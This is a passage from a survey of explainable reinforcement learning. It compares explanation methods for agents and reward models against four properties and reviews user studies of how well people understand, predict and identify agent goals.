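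The message therefore seems to have helped mainly by making clear what the new demonstrations were about. Most people said they had concentrated on the feature it named, whereas those who watched the robot's attempt often misjudged what was wrong. People did not find the task significantly less demanding with the message. Five people preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's attempt and two preferred no guidance. The researchers made sure the message always named the right feature, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the program names the wrong one.

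### The four tests

| Method | Contrastive test | Causal test | Selection test | Social test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual trajectories | Partly passes | Passes for the whole change in behaviour | Partly passes | Fails |
| Edits along 15 attributes | Partly passes | Partly passes | Partly passes | Fails |
| RewardExplainer | Passes | Passes in fewer than half of cases | Partly passes | Fails |
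| Tracing to human choices | Fails | Unproven | Fails | Fails |
| Naming a neglected feature | Fails | Unproven | Passes | Partly passes |

Counterfactual trajectories offer a contrast, but the program chooses the alternative and leaves the user to work out how it differs from the original. Letting users propose their own alternative would be easy, because a reward model can score any path. The hospital's engineer could then directly compare crawling with walking pace.

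The method from Jiang and colleagues can cite a feature that both answers share. Suppose two answers are equally polite and the more accurate one scores higher. Making that answer rude might drop its score below the other's, so the method would count politeness as relevant, although politeness doesn't explain why the answer scored higher. This is the same mistake as blaming oxygen for the Challenger explosion, and it may be one reason the AI judge gave the method only 0.69 out of 2 for contrast. RewardExplainer avoids the mistake when it names a behaviour found in only one answer. Neither tracing a bad answer to human choices nor naming a neglected feature involves a foil.

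Causes are easier to test in a reward model than in a robot, since an engineer can change an answer or a path and score it again. But one change can affect several things. The car that swerves also gets closer to the next lane, and the engineer would need another comparison to find out whether the swerve or the closeness lowered its reward. Similarly, an edit that makes an answer less polite may also make it less clear. Once trained, RewardExplainer writes its explanations without testing them, so an engineer should run both edits before relying on an explanation.

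Most of these methods give short explanations but don't adapt them to why someone is asking. Tracing can return a long list of comparisons, chosen only because they are close to the bad answer. The robot arm's message does better because it names the one feature where people's help is most useful. In the simulated version of the task, a language model also filtered out objects that people were unlikely to care about, such as a fork on the table.

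People were also invited to reply to the message with a new demonstration, but they couldn't ask what the message meant. When it mentioned distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved the arm as far away as they could. With one follow-up question, they could have learned which the robot needed.

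## What experiments with people show

An explanation of the delivery robot could have all four properties and still not help the hospital guard predict where the robot will go next. Only experiments with people can show whether these properties improve understanding, and the answer depends partly on what researchers measure.

### Five ways to measure success

Suppose a researcher gives the guard an explanation of the robot's detours. She could measure its success in several ways:

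| Measure | What the guard does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Chooses between two explanations | Shows what he likes, not what he learned |
| Satisfaction | Rates the explanation, for example from 1 to 5 | Also records only his opinion |
| Prediction | Says which corridor the robot will take next | He may be able to guess without the explanation |
| Goal identification | Says whether the robot cares more about collisions or energy | Requires agents with different known goals |
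| Task performance | Works with the robot to deliver parcels | The team may do well for other reasons |

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call measures of opinion subjective and measures of what people do objective. They argue that researchers rely too much on opinions, which can depend on who answers and how the question is worded. They think an explanation should be actionable, meaning it changes what people can do. They still want researchers to ask for opinions, because someone who is confident and wrong may be worse off than someone who had no explanation.

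People's opinions of an explanation do not always match how well they understand it, because they may like one that is easy to follow without noticing that they have misunderstood it. The objective measures can also give conflicting results. The guard might predict the robot's next turn because only one corridor is open, without knowing the robot's goal. Or he might know that it avoids collisions but not which of two crowded corridors it will choose. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so correctly predicting one of them may show little understanding of its longer plans.

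### Reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had not studied computer science or AI. The agent played a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four objects on each map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

Participants watched the agent make 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted which object it would attack. One group saw reward bars, a chart of the agent's Q-values for each type of reward. A second group saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

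People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw none, but neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than those who had not. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a fault in the agent. The bars showed heavy predicted losses from harming friends even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. The agent had learned with a version of drSARSA, so its Q-values reflected the random attacks on friends it made while exploring. Once trained, it seemed never to attack friends if it had another option. People with no background in AI could therefore spot a fault that the agent's behaviour alone did not reveal, although only a few did.

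The explanations did not reliably help people predict what the agent would do. No group got better over the 14 decisions, and the most useful explanation varied with the situation. In one case, the agent's choice depended largely on its own health, and everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly. In three other cases, people who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and people who saw neither made the best. One person without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both tried to take everything into account. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

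A better description doesn't necessarily lead to a better prediction, because people had to predict each attack before they saw its explanation and could only apply what they had learned from earlier maps.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) chose a task closer to what reward bars show. They trained agents with different priorities and asked people which of two rewards each agent prioritized, such as the reward for driving fast or the one for staying in the right-hand lane. After exclusions, 127 people judged agents on a simulated motorway and 159 judged agents playing *Ms. Pac-Man*.

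Some people saw a policy summary, which showed the moments when the agent's choice mattered most, while others saw random moments. Two of the four groups also saw reward bars. The bars significantly improved people's judgments in both games. The summaries helped only people without reward bars, and only in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Adding summaries to reward bars gave no significant overall gain in either game.

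Summaries may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time with bars and a summary, 44% with bars and random moments, 26% with a summary alone and 18% with random moments alone. The difference between 55% and 44% is too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

Septon and colleagues suggest that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. If the tallest bar is labelled "eating normal pills", it nearly answers a question about whether the agent prefers normal pills. The bars also came with still pictures, while the other groups watched videos, so the format may have affected the results. And the agents learned with HRA, so the bars may have included rewards that the agents never collected, like the gold in Cliffworld.

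In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the chart showed bars only for the action the agent took, so people could not compare it with another action. The bars still clearly improved their judgments, so naming the kinds of reward can help people identify an agent's priorities even when the explanation has no foil.

Amitai and colleagues later compared reward bars with COViz, their videos of the path an agent rejected. They also asked people to judge what driving agents cared about. In one experiment, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation. In another, 49 people saw all three kinds:

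| Explanation | Correct judgments, 115 people | Correct judgments, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's driving | 31% | Not included |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone. This fits the argument that reward types need to be connected to events in the world. But the chart in the combined version had bars for both the chosen and the rejected action, while the chart on its own had bars only for the chosen one, so the extra comparison may have helped as much as the video did.

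People's opinions did not match their results. Of the 49 people who saw all the explanations, 28 ranked COViz first, although it led to the fewest correct judgments. The combination led to the most correct judgments, but 26 people ranked it last. One called it "too confusing". In the other experiment, satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Causal explanations

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal graph on 120 people, who watched an agent play *StarCraft II*. After each of five clips, people could ask why the agent had taken an action or why it had not taken another. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. The researchers gave 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know". They also calculated the scores with no points for "I don't know", which gives these success rates:

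| Explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 68% |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 63% |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 56% |
| None | 53% |

People made significantly better predictions with the simpler causal graph than with the list of variables or no explanation. They also rated the graph as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the list. But they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher or trust the agent significantly more.

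This is good evidence that the causal explanations as a whole helped, but it doesn't show which part did. They named the agent's goal, left out the middle steps of long causal chains, and contrasted two actions when someone asked a "why not" question. The list of variables also described an effect of the action, so it included some causal information too. Some people may also have predicted better because the graph taught them more about the game, not about the agent.

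In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learned causal graphs from recordings of an agent's play instead of drawing them by hand. Eight experienced strategy-game players predicted what would happen next in a simpler game, *MicroRTS*. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with the causal graph, and four out of eight with SHAP values and access to earlier moments in the game. Zhang and colleagues present this as exploratory, since eight people are too few for a reliable comparison. They also say that the graph imitates the agent's behaviour and does not reveal its internal reasoning.

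One expert misread the graph at first, confused by arrows showing that each of two kinds of unit reduced the number of the other. The experimenter explained that this was a trade-off, which the expert could not have learned from the graph alone, and the expert then agreed that it made sense.

Other researchers have measured how well people work with an agent. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation in human-agent teams and found that counterfactual explanations helped, while confidence scores had shortcomings. This fits Miller's claim that probabilities explain less well than causes, because a confidence score shows how sure an agent is without giving a reason.

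### How much to tell people

The designer of a hospital robot could tell staff exactly how many points the robot gains or loses for each action, or just say that its top priority is avoiding collisions. Sanneman and Shah compared many ways of explaining a reward function, the rule that assigns such points, in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When reward functions had more features, people understood them less well and found the task more demanding. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of it took more mental effort. Simplified descriptions, which the researchers call abstractions, supported understanding better than any other indirect method and reduced mental effort when the reward function was complex.

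A simplified description can be short because it leaves out detail or because it distorts the truth. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*, Sanneman and Tucker (2023) varied the complexity and distortion of such descriptions. To measure understanding, they asked people to rank features by importance and pick the behaviour that best fitted the reward function. More complex descriptions took more effort, and people understood less when the descriptions were more distorted.

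These results support selection as a way of saving effort, but they don't show that people understand more when they hear less, since direct information worked best. The descriptions also summarised a whole reward function, whereas the selection test is whether an explanation picks out the causes relevant to a particular question.

People may also want more than one or two causes. In a pilot study by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people saw pairs of explanations for an agent crossing a small grid and chose the one that helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations that gave ample information, and those that described the agent's strategy rather than a single action. But the grid was so simple that the reason for a single move may have been obvious. The study also measured preference, and Anderson and colleagues found that people can be given more information than they can use.

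Some of the explanations in the pilot study were contrastive. But when the researchers asked people what had guided their choices, the options covered length, amount of information, strategy and timing, not contrast. The results therefore don't show whether people preferred contrastive explanations.

### When contrast did not help

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, found no advantage for contrast. They asked people to predict the moves of Bob, a player in a maze, using a decision tree, which leads through a series of true-or-false conditions to an answer. In a complete tree, every path ended in a move, such as "up". In a contrastive tree, some paths ended in a move and others in a statement that Bob did the same as another player, Alice, whose rule people had memorised beforehand. Alice moved up if her vertical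 position was below 10 and down otherwise, and stayed put if something was in the way.

A small tree had four or five possible endings and a large one had nine or ten. The researchers told people to put accuracy before speed. Since most answers were correct, they used response time as their main measure of how well each explanation worked. They analysed results from 51 people:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty | Correct answers, complete and contrastive |
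|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete easier | 86% and 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier | 83% and 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference | 90% and 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% and 92% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that people generally prefer complete explanations when they are no larger than contrastive ones. By "prefer" they mean that people answered faster or found the task easier, not that they were asked to choose. Contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when about half the size.

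This result is a serious problem for the view that contrast makes every explanation easier. It does not count against the claim that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, because nobody in the experiment was asking why Bob did anything. The trees described his moves without giving reasons for them, and the researchers had generated his rules at random, so he had no goals to cite. A tree could show that Bob goes left where Alice would go up, but it did not explain the difference.

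The researchers also chose the foil. A guard who expects the robot to take the short corridor already has that alternative in mind. People in the maze experiment had no reason to expect Bob to act like Alice, so they had to recall her rule and apply it to the map. When the researchers checked, 98% of people remembered the rule, which suggests that applying it was harder.

The result weakens the argument that contrast helps because it keeps explanations short. Listeners have to supply whatever the explainer leaves out, and this could take effort even when they choose their own foil, for example if the guard has only a vague idea of what the robot normally does. The exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, since contrasts with people's own choices had no clear advantage there.

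Contrast may also become more useful as complete explanations get larger. Narayanan and colleagues used trees that fit on a screen. Most people could follow them, but 36 of the original 87 failed practice questions and were excluded. A complete description of a real robot's policy would be far larger, and people might only be able to use a short account of how it differs from a familiar robot's.

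### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four methods on the same task. They trained four *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, each with its own goal: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as soon as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and tried to identify the goals. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People also rated how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the agent's goal:

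| Explanation | Correct goals | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought a description of the next action helped them almost as much as the video did, but they did little better than guessing with it. When they felt very confident about an answer based on the description, they were right only 21% of the time. This supports Gyevnar and Towers's warning about relying on opinions. It also shows why a good explanation of one action may not reveal a goal, since Ms. Pac-Man might turn left to eat a dot or to escape a ghost.

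The results look worse than those for reward bars in the earlier studies, but the methods and questions were different. Towers and colleagues tested a reward forecast, not reward decomposition. The forecast showed how much reward the agent expected and when, but not what the reward was for. From this, people identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other goals, their accuracy was close to chance. Bars labelled "dots" and "ghosts" would probably have helped much more, but they would also have nearly given away the answer, as in the study by Septon and colleagues.

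The most successful method showed people a video of what the agent did. The video named no cause, had no foil and didn't depend on what the viewer already knew. People can therefore learn something about an agent's goal without an explanation that has the four properties. Viewers were still wrong almost half the time, and they often mistook the agent that ate dots for the one that hunted ghosts. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show how much each method added to what people could have worked out from the game.

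### Properties tested alone and together

Most of these experiments compared complete methods, which differ in several ways at once. Only a few isolated one property:

| Property | Tested separately | Tested together with other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Narayanan and colleagues, with an assigned foil | Madumal and colleagues; Amitai and colleagues |
| Cause | None of these studies | Madumal and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
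| Selection | Sanneman and Tucker, but for complexity, not relevance | Madumal and colleagues |
| Conversation | None of these studies | Madumal and colleagues, who let people choose questions |

One of the two causal graphs for *StarCraft II* had more detail than the other, so comparing them comes close to a separate test of selection. The simpler graph led to slightly better predictions, but the difference was not significant. The comparison also tested the amount of detail, not whether the explanation chose causes that answered the question.

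A fairer test of contrast would first ask people what they had expected the agent to do. One group would then receive the agent's reasons for preferring its action to the one they had expected, and another would receive equally long reasons for preferring it to some other action. Everyone would then predict the agent's behaviour in new situations. If the first group did better, the advantage could not come from having more information or merely from seeing a comparison.

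To test whether conversation improves explanations, researchers could give everyone access to the same facts but let only some people ask follow-up questions. They could also compare answers that leave out what a person already knows with answers that repeat it. Madumal and colleagues let people ask several questions about each clip and found no significant relationship between how many they asked and how well they predicted the agent. But people chose how many questions to ask, so this result doesn't show whether being able to ask helped.

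To test whether true causes make an explanation more useful, researchers would need a different comparison. They could show some people an agent's real reward bars and others equally plausible bars from an agent with different priorities. If both groups predicted the first agent's actions equally well, knowing its real reasons would not have improved their predictions. If people with the wrong bars were just as satisfied but predicted worse, researchers could measure how much accuracy people lose when an explanation is convincing but false.
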